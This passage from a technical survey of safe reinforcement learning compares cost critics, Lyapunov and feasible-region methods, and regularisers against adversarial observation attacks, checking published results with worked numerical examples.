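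In practice, the weights are usually less extreme, because some actions become more likely and others less likely. If the ratios vary independently by about 5%, most weights after 50 steps lie between 0.66 and 1.34. But over the Safety Gym robot's 1,000 steps, the same variation means that a thousand old episodes provide only about as much information as 80 new ones.

If the combined data count as enough fresh episodes to meet the earlier conditions on N, the theorem gives the same guarantee for the next policy. But the proof treats π_k as fixed when it averages over the old episodes, even though those episodes helped to determine π_k, so the theorem does not account for this dependence. For example, if few of the old episodes happened to hit a hazard on the shortcut, the update favours the shortcut, and reusing the same episodes makes it look safe again.

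### Navigation and cart-pole tests

In the navigation test described earlier, the off-policy version added 100 episodes from the preceding policy to each update. The extra data reduced the number of updates needed only when Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Without clipping, it made little difference.

Clipping reduces noise but reintroduces bias. In the fork example, if both probabilities rise only from 0.1 to 0.15, the hazardous episodes should have a weight of 2.25. Clipping cuts this weight to 1.2, so the expected estimate is 1.2 instead of the true cost of 2.25. The ordinary surrogate gives 2, which is closer. The safety theorem assumes unclipped weights, so it does not cover the version that performed best.

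In the second test, a cart had to balance a pole without hitting a wall. All the methods kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. Both versions of RSGF-RL did better than CPO, and the clipped off-policy version did best.

In this test, Mestres and colleagues split each batch of 30 episodes in two and made an update with each half, so the second half was one update old when it was used. The off-policy version therefore made 600 updates, compared with 300 for the on-policy version, and it also capped the length of each step. Either difference could explain some of its advantage. Both tests used five seeds, and neither reused data more than one policy old.

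### Replay buffers and underestimated costs

Many off-policy methods avoid episode weights by learning from single steps. A replay buffer stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state from thousands of earlier policies. A cost critic Q_c(s, a) then learns to predict the cost of taking action a and following the current policy afterwards. Its target for each stored step is

c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

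where s′ is the stored next state and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. Given s and a, the cost and next state depend only on the environment, so it doesn't matter which policy chose a.

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that replay improves safety because algorithms that need more samples usually cause more violations. Its method, CVPO, also uses states from the replay buffer instead of those the current policy would visit. Some of the mismatch between earlier policies and the current one therefore remains, since the buffer may hold many states that the current policy no longer reaches.

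The critic also tends to underestimate cost. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only because of error. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 25, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The lower of the two predictions is 20 three times out of four, so it averages 22.5. The critic is then trained with such predictions as targets for earlier states, so the error can build up.

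Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian version of the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), severely underestimates cost. They checked its predictions by running the current policy for 100 test episodes at a time. They also explain that such errors do more harm for cost than for reward, because reward predictions can all be too high and still rank the actions correctly, while a predicted cost has to be compared with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 27 and the critic predicts 23 under a limit of 25, λ falls when it should rise.

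The CAL method trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. The corrected cost is the average of their predictions plus k times the standard deviation. If four critics predict 18, 22, 22 and 26, the corrected cost is 23.4 at k = 0.5 and 27.7 at k = 2.

A fixed safety margin would permanently reduce reward, so CAL also uses an augmented Lagrangian to stop the policy from oscillating. The buffer then fills with data from policies close to the current one, the critics' predictions become more similar, and the margin shrinks. In two example tasks, the corrected prediction gradually approached the measured cost, as Wu and colleagues intended.

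The correction cannot detect an error that all the critics share. On a button-pressing task where costs were rare, even the corrected predictions were too low early in training. This is a bad time to underestimate costs because the policy has had the least practice at avoiding hazards.

CAL earned more reward than the other off-policy methods with the same small amount of data, and matched leading on-policy methods with far fewer samples and violations. The runs lasted 100,000 to 500,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the C-TRPO experiments. In an ablation, setting k to zero left the policy over the limit on two of three tasks. Removing the augmented Lagrangian caused severe oscillations.

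Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on an advertising platform that could change its bidding policy only once a week, a setting where data from earlier policies should help most. The policy had to maximise advertisers' payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. Over four weeks and 204.8 million bids, CAL brought in about twice the payments of CUP, the next best method. CAL had the lowest violation rate of the methods in the last two weeks, at 18.2% and 17.3%, but not in the first two.

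### SGPC: a second multiplier that does not fall

SAC-Lag's multiplier λ decreases once the predicted cost is below the limit, so the reward term can push the policy back over the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds a second multiplier, μ, that never decreases.

For each state sampled from the buffer, SGPC tries small random changes Δa to the policy's action and picks the one that minimises

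0.1‖Δa‖₁ + [Q_c(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d]_+,

where ‖Δa‖₁ is the total size of the change and ĝ corrects the critic's average error. If the corrected cost of the original action is 28 and the limit is 25, leaving it alone scores 3. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the cost to 26 scores 1.02, so SGPC prefers it. Training then pulls the policy towards the changed action with weight μ, and μ grows in proportion to the size of the change. The pull stops when no change is needed, but it returns at full strength if the policy drifts out again. The robot still carries out its original action, so this is not a safety filter.

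The correction ĝ is the critic's average prediction minus the average discounted cost in recent episodes. If the critic predicts 20 on average and the robot's recent cost is 24, ĝ is −4 and every prediction rises by 4. CAL infers its correction from disagreement between critics, whereas SGPC compares predictions with recent measured costs, which can expose errors shared by every critic in a group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages cover different states and different remaining lengths of time, so ĝ is only a heuristic. The update for λ doesn't use ĝ. It also evaluates the changed, lower-cost action instead of the one the robot takes, so λ may be too low.

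SGPC also enforces a stricter limit than the original problem because it compares d with the predicted cost of each state and action, not with the average over episodes. In the two-route example, the best policy mixes a shortcut costing 35 with a detour costing 15. If the detour were among its candidate actions, SGPC would replace the shortcut with the detour every time, reducing the return from 20 to 10. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum stays the same if it satisfies the new constraint, but the best policy in this example does not.

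The table compares two versions of SAC, one with PID control of λ and one with SGPC, at a limit of 25. Each result is an average over five seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed.

| Task | PID reward | PID cost | SGPC reward | SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,618 | 27.9 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,521 | 3.0 | 2,658 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1,128 | 34.1 | 1,121 | 4.0 |
| Walker | 1,608 | 17.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
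| Humanoid | 5,697 | 8.9 | 6,006 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal | 26.2 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| CarGoal | 34.8 | 23.1 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| PointButton | 33.2 | 22.0 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

SGPC stayed within the limit on every task, usually by a wide margin, as expected from its stricter constraint. Its reward was somewhat lower on the navigation tasks but much higher on Ant and Walker. Without the μ term, the reward on Walker fell from 2,831 to 861. SAC with SGPC kept its average cost below 2 on all four tasks tested with a limit of 5.

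On Hopper, the cost was 4.0 with 16 candidate actions, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. These results suggest that the number of candidates matters more than Liu and colleagues conclude. With so few seeds, the differences may be variation between runs, but the cost with 64 candidates clearly exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues also did not compare SGPC with CAL, so it's unclear whether the second multiplier improves on a cautious critic.

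### Constraint extrapolation

Old measurements can also show where the cost is heading. Constraint extrapolation, or ConEx, is a method for general constrained optimisation that Boob, Deng and Lan presented in *Stochastic First-order Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Functional Constrained Optimization* (2019). It estimates the constraint at the last two iterates and extends the trend to the next one. Let ℓ_k be a linear estimate of the cost of iterate k minus the limit, built from the value and gradient at the iterate before. In its simplest form, the prediction is

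ℓ_k + (ℓ_k − ℓ_{k−1}).

If the last two values are −3 and −1, the prediction is +1, so the multiplier starts to rise while both iterates are still feasible. *Stochastic Zeroth-order Functional Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes this step as a way to add momentum, and adapts ConEx to problems where an algorithm has to estimate gradients from noisy values.

When the multiplier adds up these predictions, the newest violation counts twice, as in the optimistic Lagrangian methods. The main difference is that ConEx uses linear estimates instead of measured costs.

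ConEx has convergence guarantees for convex problems, and *Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm with Last iterate Convergence Guarantees for Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) extends them to the last iterate of an augmented version. These guarantees do not make the early iterates safe. *Level Constrained First Order Methods for Function Constrained Optimization* (2022) notes that these iterates can be arbitrarily infeasible, and that ConEx needs a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier. It uses ConEx to solve a series of convex subproblems within a nonconvex problem. Reaching an error of 1/K this way takes about K⁴ ConEx iterations, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many iterations.

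No published work appears to test ConEx itself in reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from optimistic methods and PID control, which update their multipliers by nearly the same rule. A test would need to show whether the linear estimates help, since they require a cost gradient at each update and any noise in that gradient would carry over to them.

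## Lyapunov functions and safe regions computed from the last policy

Data from π_k doesn't show which states π_{k+1} will visit. Two methods address this by using π_k to compute a condition that π_{k+1} must meet in every state. The Lyapunov method keeps the usual limit on expected cost, while feasible policy iteration allows no violations.

### A cost allowance in every state

In control theory, a Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, much like its energy, that never rises as the system runs. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a function to track how much cost a policy may still incur. Their function L is never negative, is at most d in the starting state s_0, and is zero once the episode ends. When π_k chooses the actions, it also satisfies

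c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) in every state s,

where c(s) is the cost of being in s and s′ is the next state.

Any other policy that satisfies this inequality in every state is feasible. In the starting state, L(s_0) is at least the first step's cost plus the expected value of L(s_1). L(s_1) is at least the second step's cost plus the expected value of L(s_2). Applying the inequality at every step until the episode ends shows that the policy's expected total cost is at most L(s_0), which is at most d, regardless of how often the policy visits each state.

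The simplest choice for L is V_k, the expected remaining cost under π_k. This works if π_k is feasible, but it doesn't allow a higher cost in any state. The method therefore adds an allowance ε(s) to the cost of each state and sets L to the expected remaining sum of costs and allowances under π_k. The total allowance over an episode under π_k can be at most the slack.

Suppose the limit is 25, π_k has a cost of 20 and every episode lasts 100 steps. Spreading the slack evenly gives an allowance of 5/100 = 0.05 per step. L is then V_k plus 0.05 for each remaining step, and the condition becomes

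E[A_k(s, a)] ≤ 0.05 in every state, with a drawn from π_{k+1}.

By the performance difference lemma, each of the 100 steps adds at most 0.05 to the expected cost, so the total rises by at most 5. With discounting, an even allowance per step is (1 − γ)(d − J_C(π_k)).

In the earlier fork example, CPO's surrogate predicted a cost of 11 for a policy that really cost 36. Under π_k, the robot always reaches the fork and takes the right-hand path one time in ten, so it makes 1.1 decisions per episode on average. The policy's cost is 1, which is 24 below the limit of 25 and leaves an equal allowance of about 21.8 for each decision. On the right-hand path, L is 10 + 21.8 = 31.8, which caps the probability of cutting through the hazards at 0.318. At the fork, L is 25, which caps the probability of turning right at about 0.79. A policy that sets both probabilities to their caps costs exactly 25. The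 Lyapunov condition rejects the policy that cost 36, but it also rejects setting both probabilities to 0.5, which is feasible.

The allowances can differ between states. Chow and colleagues also use a linear program to maximise their sum over all states, and its solution gives the entire slack to the state that π_k visits least. In the fork example, this is the right-hand path, which gets an allowance of 240. The robot may then cut through the hazards every time it gets there, but it may not turn right more often than before. Its cost can reach only 10, so most of the limit goes unused.

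### When the condition excludes the best policy

Safe policy iteration, the exact version of the method, recomputes L after every update. In each state, it chooses the permitted action probabilities that give the highest return if the agent follows π_k afterwards. Since π_k's action probabilities are always permitted, the return never falls in any state. If π_0 is feasible and the values are exact, the method has anytime safety.

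With an even allowance, the policy can only slowly concentrate extra cost in one place. Suppose the robot passes one gap per episode, and cutting through the hazards there adds 5 to its cost. With a slack of 5, it could do this every time and remain feasible, but an allowance of 0.05 permits it only 1% of the time. Later updates raise this probability, but the allowance shrinks along with the slack, so reaching 50% takes 69 updates.

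Training can get stuck permanently when no slack is left. Suppose there are two such gaps, and cutting through adds 10 to the return at the first and 2 at the second. If π_k has used up the limit by cutting through only at the second, the best policy would cut through only at the first instead. The condition forbids any increase in cost at the first gap, even if the robot stops cutting through at the second. The robot also keeps cutting through at the second gap after the update, because stopping would lower the return. CPO could switch gaps, since its constraint averages over states.

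Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains an optimal policy if π_k is close enough to one. For episodes of at most T steps and costs of at most 1 per step, one part of their condition requires the total variation distance between π_k and that optimal policy to be at most slack/(2T²) in every state. This is 0.00025 for the 100-step robot with a slack of 5. The theorem also uses allowances that depend on the unknown optimal policy. The practical algorithm uses the even or linear-program allowances instead, and is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

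### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while hitting at most five obstacles on average. Each move had a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring square. When the dynamics were known, safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density from 0 to 50%. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to violate the limit as the density rose.

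They also tested an older state-by-state rule, which caps the expected cost of the next step at d/T regardless of the last policy. With a limit d of 5 and a maximum T of 200 steps, the cap is 0.025. A square with obstacles on three sides can exceed the cap through random moves alone, since each obstacle adds 0.0125. The resulting policies were safe but barely better than the cautious starting policy.

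The learning experiments used neural networks instead of exact values and started training from a random policy. Once the Lyapunov methods found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. Lagrangian training often earned less reward and violated the limit more, even though Chow and colleagues had chosen its multiplier by an extensive search.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the learned values contain errors. If a network underestimates the cost advantage by 0.05 in every state, the 100-step robot's cost can rise by 10 instead of 5. An error of this size is easy to make when the total cost is around 20.

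### Projecting parameters or actions

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to robots in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*. Their first version projects the policy's parameters onto the permitted set, using linear models of the constraints. Continuous states would create infinitely many constraints, so this version replaces them with their average over sampled states. If the allowance is spread evenly, the average is the same linearised limit that CPO uses. This version therefore gives up the protection against changes in which states the policy visits.

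Their other version projects actions. The policy network proposes an action a, and a final layer changes it as little as possible until

(a − a_k)·g ≤ ε,

where a_k is the action π_k would take in the same state and g is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the action. Suppose each extra unit of speed adds 2 to the predicted cost, π_k would drive at 0.5 and the network proposes 0.8. The predicted increase is 0.6, so with an allowance of 0.05 the layer reduces the speed to 0.525. This keeps a separate condition for every state, but it relies on a linear model of a learned prediction.

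Both versions work with PPO and with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. On four simulated tasks with ten seeds each, both versions soon brought costs below the limit. Under Lagrangian training, the cost hovered around the limit, even after a search for the best starting multiplier. Projecting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than projecting parameters. The DDPG versions tended to learn faster, while the PPO versions controlled cost more tightly. Chow and colleagues attribute DDPG's looser control to the mismatch between old data and the current policy.

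The experiments don't show whether either Lyapunov version beats the original CPO algorithm, because the baseline was the PPO version of parameter projection, without CPO's line search.

In a simulated navigation task with a limit on collision energy, every method ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness and a limit they consider too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the energy limit more often than Lagrangian training did. A policy trained with action projection drove a real Fetch robot about 500 metres around an office. The robot avoided people and sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path.

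### Feasible policy iteration

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) requires the robot to satisfy the constraint at every step. This is impossible from some states, for example if the robot is moving too fast to stop before a hazard. A policy's safe region, which the paper calls its feasible region, is the set of states from which following the policy never violates the constraint.

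To find this region, the method computes

F_k(s) = γ^N,

where N is the number of steps before the first violation when π_k starts from s. If there is never a violation, F_k(s) is zero. The next policy then follows two rules:

- Inside π_k's safe region, it takes the action with the highest return among those that keep the robot in the region.
- Outside the region, it takes the action that leads to the lowest F_k and ignores reward.

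Suppose a corridor has a dock at square 0 and a pit at square 10. Under π_0, the robot waits if it is at the dock and otherwise drives towards the pit, so the safe region contains only the dock. F_0 falls with distance from the pit, so the next policy drives the robot towards the dock from every square between them, and its safe region covers squares 0 to 9. A robot at the dock had to stay there during the first update, but in the next one it may leave to collect a reward anywhere in that region.

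The safe region can't shrink, because a robot that starts inside π_k's region stays there under π_{k+1}, and no state in that region violates the constraint. Returns inside the region can't fall either. π_k's action keeps the robot in the region, so it is always among the candidates, and the action π_{k+1} chooses is at least as good if π_k is followed afterwards. Applying this comparison at every later step shows that following π_{k+1} throughout is at least as good as following π_k.

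Yang and colleagues also prove that F_k approaches its best possible value and that each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. These results assume exact calculations, a finite number of states, and deterministic dynamics and policies.

### Zero violations instead of a cost limit

Feasible policy iteration effectively sets the cost limit to zero wherever zero is achievable. In the two-route example, both routes incur some cost, so the start lies outside every safe region. The method therefore ignores the return and delays the first violation as long as possible. If the shortcut's first hazard comes later than the detour's, the method may choose the shortcut even though its total cost is higher. The Lyapunov method, starting from the detour, could move directly to the even mixture, with a cost of 25, because both routes branch from a single state.

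In return, both methods protect individual states, which a limit on average cost does not. Under feasible policy iteration, a state that is safe under one policy remains safe under all later ones. If the Lyapunov condition allows an extra 0.05 per step, a robot with 40 steps left has an expected remaining cost at most 2 higher than under π_k, whatever state it is in. CPO can accept a large cost increase in a rarely visited state if the average stays low. Neither method needs a trust region in its exact form.

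### When a neural network learns the region

A safe region cannot be calculated exactly when states are continuous. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents related algorithms that must go through every state and action, so they work only in discrete spaces. The paper suggests using neural networks to scale them up.

Yang and colleagues' practical version, FPI-SAC, trains a network to predict F. The network's output never reaches exactly zero, so the algorithm treats any value below 0.1 as safe. With γ = 0.99, a state counts as safe even if the policy will violate the constraint 230 steps later. If outcomes are random, F becomes an average, and a state with a 9% chance of a violation at the next step also counts as safe.

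The safe region is also no longer guaranteed to grow. FPI-SAC uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the next policy inside the last region, and Yang and colleagues argue that this preserves the expansion. But as with IPO, an update can overshoot the barrier. The argument can also fail if the network labels even one unsafe state as safe, because the next policy may drive the robot there. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) adds that training a policy together with its feasibility values can be unstable.

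The network also needs violations in its training data to learn where they happen. Without any, it can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. This makes the method hard to use on a real robot unless the violations come from a simulator or existing records.

### Tests of the learned regions

On four small grid worlds, feasible policy iteration quickly reached zero violations and the optimal return, while a Lagrangian version of the same learning algorithm was slower and oscillated. Yang and colleagues then tested FPI-SAC on four standard control tasks with three seeds. The table shows the share of test episodes with a violation.

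| Task | FPI-SAC | CPO | SAC-Lag | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Keeping in lane | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Pendulum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Quadrotor | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 100% |

FPI-SAC also closed 75% to 99% of the gap in return between a random policy and a near-optimal controller that knew the dynamics. However, the percentages in the table suggest that each task had only about 15 to 24 starting states, so the zeros come from few episodes. On four Safety Gym tasks, FPI-SAC kept violations near zero and had returns similar to or higher than the other methods.

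A later benchmark of a closely related method was less favourable. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, tested feasible region iteration, an earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers that also learns F. Late in training, it violated the constraint in 4.8% of episodes on PointGoal and 6.6% on CarGoal, compared with 50.2% and 46.9% for CPO. These two comparisons favour feasible region iteration because CPO limits average cost, which allows some violations. On RacecarGoal, though, feasible region iteration violated the constraint in 83.6% of episodes, compared with 26.1% for CPO. It also earned the highest return there, as one might expect if the learned region included unsafe states.

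## Robustness limits set by the previous policy

In feasible policy iteration, the previous policy π_k determines which states the next policy π_{k+1} may enter. The previous policy can also set a limit on returns. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses limits of this kind to train policies that keep earning reward when their observations are wrong.

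### Attacks on observations

Suppose the robot turns away whenever its sensor shows a hazard less than 0.50 metres ahead. If an attacker can shift the reading by 0.05 metres, a true distance of 0.48 can appear as 0.53, and the robot drives on. This attack changes only the observation, whereas RRPO addresses problems where the dynamics are uncertain.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that replaces each true state s with an observation h(s). The perturbation budget ε limits how far the adversary can shift each component. Let h* be the adversary that lowers the return most. The attacked policy π^wc takes action a in state s with probability π(a|h*(s)), and J(π^wc) is the worst-case return.

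For a fixed policy with known dynamics, dynamic programming can find h*. In each state, the adversary picks the observation that leads to the lowest expected reward plus discounted future value. Finding the best policy is harder, because a change that protects the policy in one state can make it more vulnerable in another. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which no policy is best in every state.

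Training on attacked episodes as a defence can greatly reduce returns, both with and without attacks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary PPO earned a return of 3,168 without attacks and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. PPO trained with attacks on half of its steps earned 174 and 42, respectively.

### Three penalties for fragile policies

Three later methods add a penalty to the training objective instead of using attacked episodes. They can use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs for every observation within the budget.

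For each visited state, SA-Reg, from Zhang and colleagues, finds the allowed observation that changes the action probabilities most, and penalises the KL divergence between the original and changed probabilities. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the divergence is half the squared shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives a divergence of 0.02. On Hopper, SA-Reg kept the return above 1,200 under the same five attacks.

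*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces Radial, which evaluates PPO's objective at pessimistic probabilities. Radial uses the lowest probability an attack could give an action if the action is better than average, and the highest if it is worse. Suppose a good action has a probability of 0.5, which an attack could reduce to 0.3. The ratio in PPO's objective is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The worst observation for one action may not be the worst for another, so these probabilities need not add up to 1. The resulting loss is at least as high as the loss any single observation could cause.

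Neither penalty looks far ahead. A robot that passes a centimetre from a hazard is fragile even if an attack barely changes its steering. WocaR-RL, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, deals with this by training a critic to predict the return under future attacks. Its target for a stored step is

r + γ × [lowest predicted value among the actions an attack could cause in the next state].

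The policy then learns to favour actions with a high value under attack, such as keeping well clear of the hazard. The critic learns from ordinary stored data, so the robot never has to run under attack. The full method also includes a version of SA-Reg's penalty that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more damage.

### The penalties as bounds on the loss from attack

Andam and colleagues connect the three penalties through Achiam and colleagues' bound on the difference between two policies, with π^wc as the second policy. Let R_max be the largest reward and A_max the largest advantage, both in absolute value. Let TV be the total variation divergence between π and π^wc, averaged over the states that π visits. The bounds on the gap J(π) − J(π^wc) are:

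- SA-Reg: 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × TV
- Radial: −1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s, a)] + 2γA_max/(1 − γ)² × TV, with a drawn from π^wc
- WocaR-RL: −1/(1 − γ) × E[A_wc(s, a)] + 4R_max/(1 − γ)² × TV, with a drawn from π

A is the ordinary advantage under π, and A_wc is the advantage when attacks continue after the action. Every bound contains TV, which SA-Reg's penalty keeps small. Andam and colleagues argue that this explains why adding SA-Reg to Radial or WocaR-RL makes policies more robust.

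The argument works for Radial. Its first term estimates the loss from the attacked actions, and the total variation (TV) term accounts for the change in which states the robot visits, much as in CPO.

The bound for WocaR-RL is equivalent to the one for SA-Reg. By the performance difference lemma, E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1 − γ) equals the gap, G. If SA-Reg's bound is B, WocaR-RL's bound is G ≤ −G + 2B, which simplifies to G ≤ B. Its first term, −G, falls as the gap grows, so minimising that term alone would favour fragile policies.

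The constants are also large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, SA-Reg's bound is 20,000 × TV. Two returns can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if attacks change the action probabilities by less than 1% on average.

### A fixed weight is a fixed multiplier

Training with one of these penalties, C, maximises J(π) − λC(π), where the designer chooses the weight λ. The Lagrangian for the constraint C(π) ≤ Δ is J(π) − λ(C(π) − Δ). When λ is fixed, the extra term λΔ is constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. Penalised training is therefore a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. Radial's objective, which gives weight κ to the ordinary loss and 1 − κ to the pessimistic one, corresponds to λ = (1 − κ)/κ.

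As with a fixed penalty on hazards, the designer can't tell in advance how much robustness a given weight will produce. Andam and colleagues therefore state the desired robustness as a limit and let training adjust λ. They call the approach RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". Both of its limits depend on π_k:

- RaC-Mono requires J(π^wc) ≥ J(π_k^wc), so the worst-case return may not fall.
- RaC-SA and RaC-Radial require J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ η|J(π_k)|, so an attack may cost at most a fraction η of the current return.

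RaC-Mono's limit is convenient because it needs only an estimate of the change from π_k, not a measurement of J(π_k^wc). But it doesn't require any particular level of robustness, so a fragile policy may remain fragile.

### Surrogates that can reject the current policy

To enforce RaC-Mono's limit, Andam and colleagues prove that J(π^wc) − J(π_k^wc) is at least

1/(1 − γ) × E[A_wc(s, a)] − K × TV(π, π^wc) − γK × TV(π, π_k),

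with s drawn from the states that π_k visited, a drawn from π, and K = 2 max|A_wc|/(1 − γ)². Here A_wc is the advantage under attacks on π_k. This result is a better argument for WocaR-RL than the earlier bound, because favouring actions with a high A_wc raises a lower limit on the worst-case return.

RaC-SA and RaC-Radial use the SA-Reg and Radial bounds on the gap. Rewriting these bounds in terms of the states that π_k visited adds a multiple of TV(π, π_k) to each.

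RaC-Mono's surrogate can make the current policy, π_k, appear to break a limit that it meets exactly. The true change at π_k is zero, but the surrogate equals the current gap minus K × TV(π_k, π_k^wc). At γ = 0.99, with a largest advantage of 1 and a TV of 0.01, the gap is at most 100 and the subtracted term is 200, so the surrogate is at most −100.

RaC-SA's surrogate is also strict. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, |J(π_k)| is at most 100, so η = 0.2 allows a gap of at most 20. The surrogate is 20,000 × TV, so an attack can change the action probabilities by only 0.1% on average before violating the constraint. At a TV of 0.01, the surrogate exceeds the allowed gap by at least 180. With a multiplier step size of 0.0001, λ then rises by at least 0.018 per update and can go from 0 to 1 within 56 updates.

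In their experiments, Andam and colleagues used grid search to choose a cap on λ between 0.05 and 1. If λ soon reaches this cap and stays there, the method effectively uses a fixed weight. A plot of λ during training would show whether this happens.

### A permitted fall of 198

In practice, RaC drops the TV(π, π_k) term from each surrogate, because keeping it would make the updates too cautious. A trust region is supposed to keep π_{k+1} close to π_k instead. If π_{k+1} satisfies the shortened surrogate, RaC-Mono's guarantee becomes

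J(π_{k+1}^wc) ≥ J(π_k^wc) − γK × TV(π_{k+1}, π_k).

With γ = 0.99, a largest advantage of 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the permitted fall is 0.99 × 20,000 × 0.01 = 198. But the performance difference lemma limits the fall to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 for any two policies with advantages this small. The guarantee is tighter than this limit only when the divergence is below about 0.005.

Even small falls in worst-case return can add up when each limit is set by the previous policy. At a divergence of 0.0001, the permitted fall is about 2 per update. A policy that starts with a worst-case return of 90 could lose all of it in 46 updates without ever exceeding the permitted fall. Using the best worst-case return so far as the limit would prevent this cumulative loss, but the algorithm would have to estimate the worst-case return itself, not just changes in it.

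For RaC-SA, the dropped term allows the gap to exceed its limit by up to 40,000R_max × TV(π_{k+1}, π_k). In the same example this is 400, which is twice the largest possible gap when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

These guarantees also apply only when the update satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays inside the trust region. The implementation uses a Lagrangian method and PPO's clipping, which don't ensure either condition.

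### When the current return is near zero

The relative limit depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. At η = 0.2, a policy with a return of 1,000 can lose up to 200 under attack, but one with a return of 10 can lose only 2. A policy with a return of zero cannot lose anything. A policy that ignores its observations would meet this limit, since attacks on them cannot affect it. At a return of −1,000, the allowance is 200 again.

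If the return rises from −100 to 100 during training, the allowance shrinks from 20 to zero and then grows back to 20, although attacks may be no more harmful when the return is near zero. λ would tend to rise just as the policy is starting to learn.

Adding a constant to every reward also changes the limit. In a task that never ends, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 100 to every return at γ = 0.99. This doesn't change which policy is best or how much an attack lowers the return. But a policy with a return of 0 and a gap of 10 breaks the limit before the change and meets it afterwards, when the allowance is 20. A minimum allowance in reward units would keep the allowance from collapsing when the return is zero, though the designer would have to choose that minimum for each task.

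### Tests against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained eight methods for 2 million steps on three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They then ran 2,328 attackers against each method on each task, using three kinds of attack:

- Robust Sarsa (432 attackers) learns how valuable each action is to the policy and looks for observations that lead to bad ones.
- SA-RL (600), from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains a second agent to choose the perturbations.
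- PA-AD (1,296) also trains an attacking agent, but with a more efficient method.

The table shows the lowest return across the three kinds of attack. "SA" stands for SA-Reg.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | −88.8 | 595.9 | 184.9 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,396.7 | 1,150.7 | 4,444.1 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670.1 | 1,156.8 | 1,603.3 |
| Radial | 4,028.1 | 858.6 | 543.3 |
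| Radial + SA | 4,613.6 | 1,053.6 | 3,977.2 |
| RaC-Radial | 3,727.8 | 1,487.1 | 4,644.0 |
| SA | 3,795.7 | 1,128.5 | 400.9 |
| RaC-SA | 4,801.8 | 1,073.8 | 3,865.9 |

Adding SA-Reg helped both Radial and WocaR-RL on every task. The improvement for WocaR-RL is partly due to how the comparison was set up, because the original method already includes a similar penalty. "WocaR-RL + SA" is closer to the method Liang and colleagues published.

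A RaC method had the highest score on each task, but the best one varied by task. RaC-Radial scored highest on Hopper and Walker2d but lower than plain Radial on HalfCheetah. RaC-Mono scored 1,603.3 on Walker2d, far below the 4,444.1 of WocaR-RL + SA. Andam and colleagues suggest that steady improvement in the worst case may be too weak a goal by itself. The attacks targeted only fully trained agents, so the results don't show whether RaC-Mono's worst-case return ever fell during training.

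Some of the leads are small compared with the variation in returns. RaC-Radial led WocaR-RL + SA by 200 on Walker2d, but the standard deviation of its return under the strongest attack was 1,333. The search for settings may also have favoured RaC. SA-Reg had four penalty weights to choose from, while RaC-SA had four multiplier step sizes, four caps and three values of η, or up to 48 combinations. The final choice of agent for every method depended on its results under attack, so a larger search had more chances to find an agent that did well.

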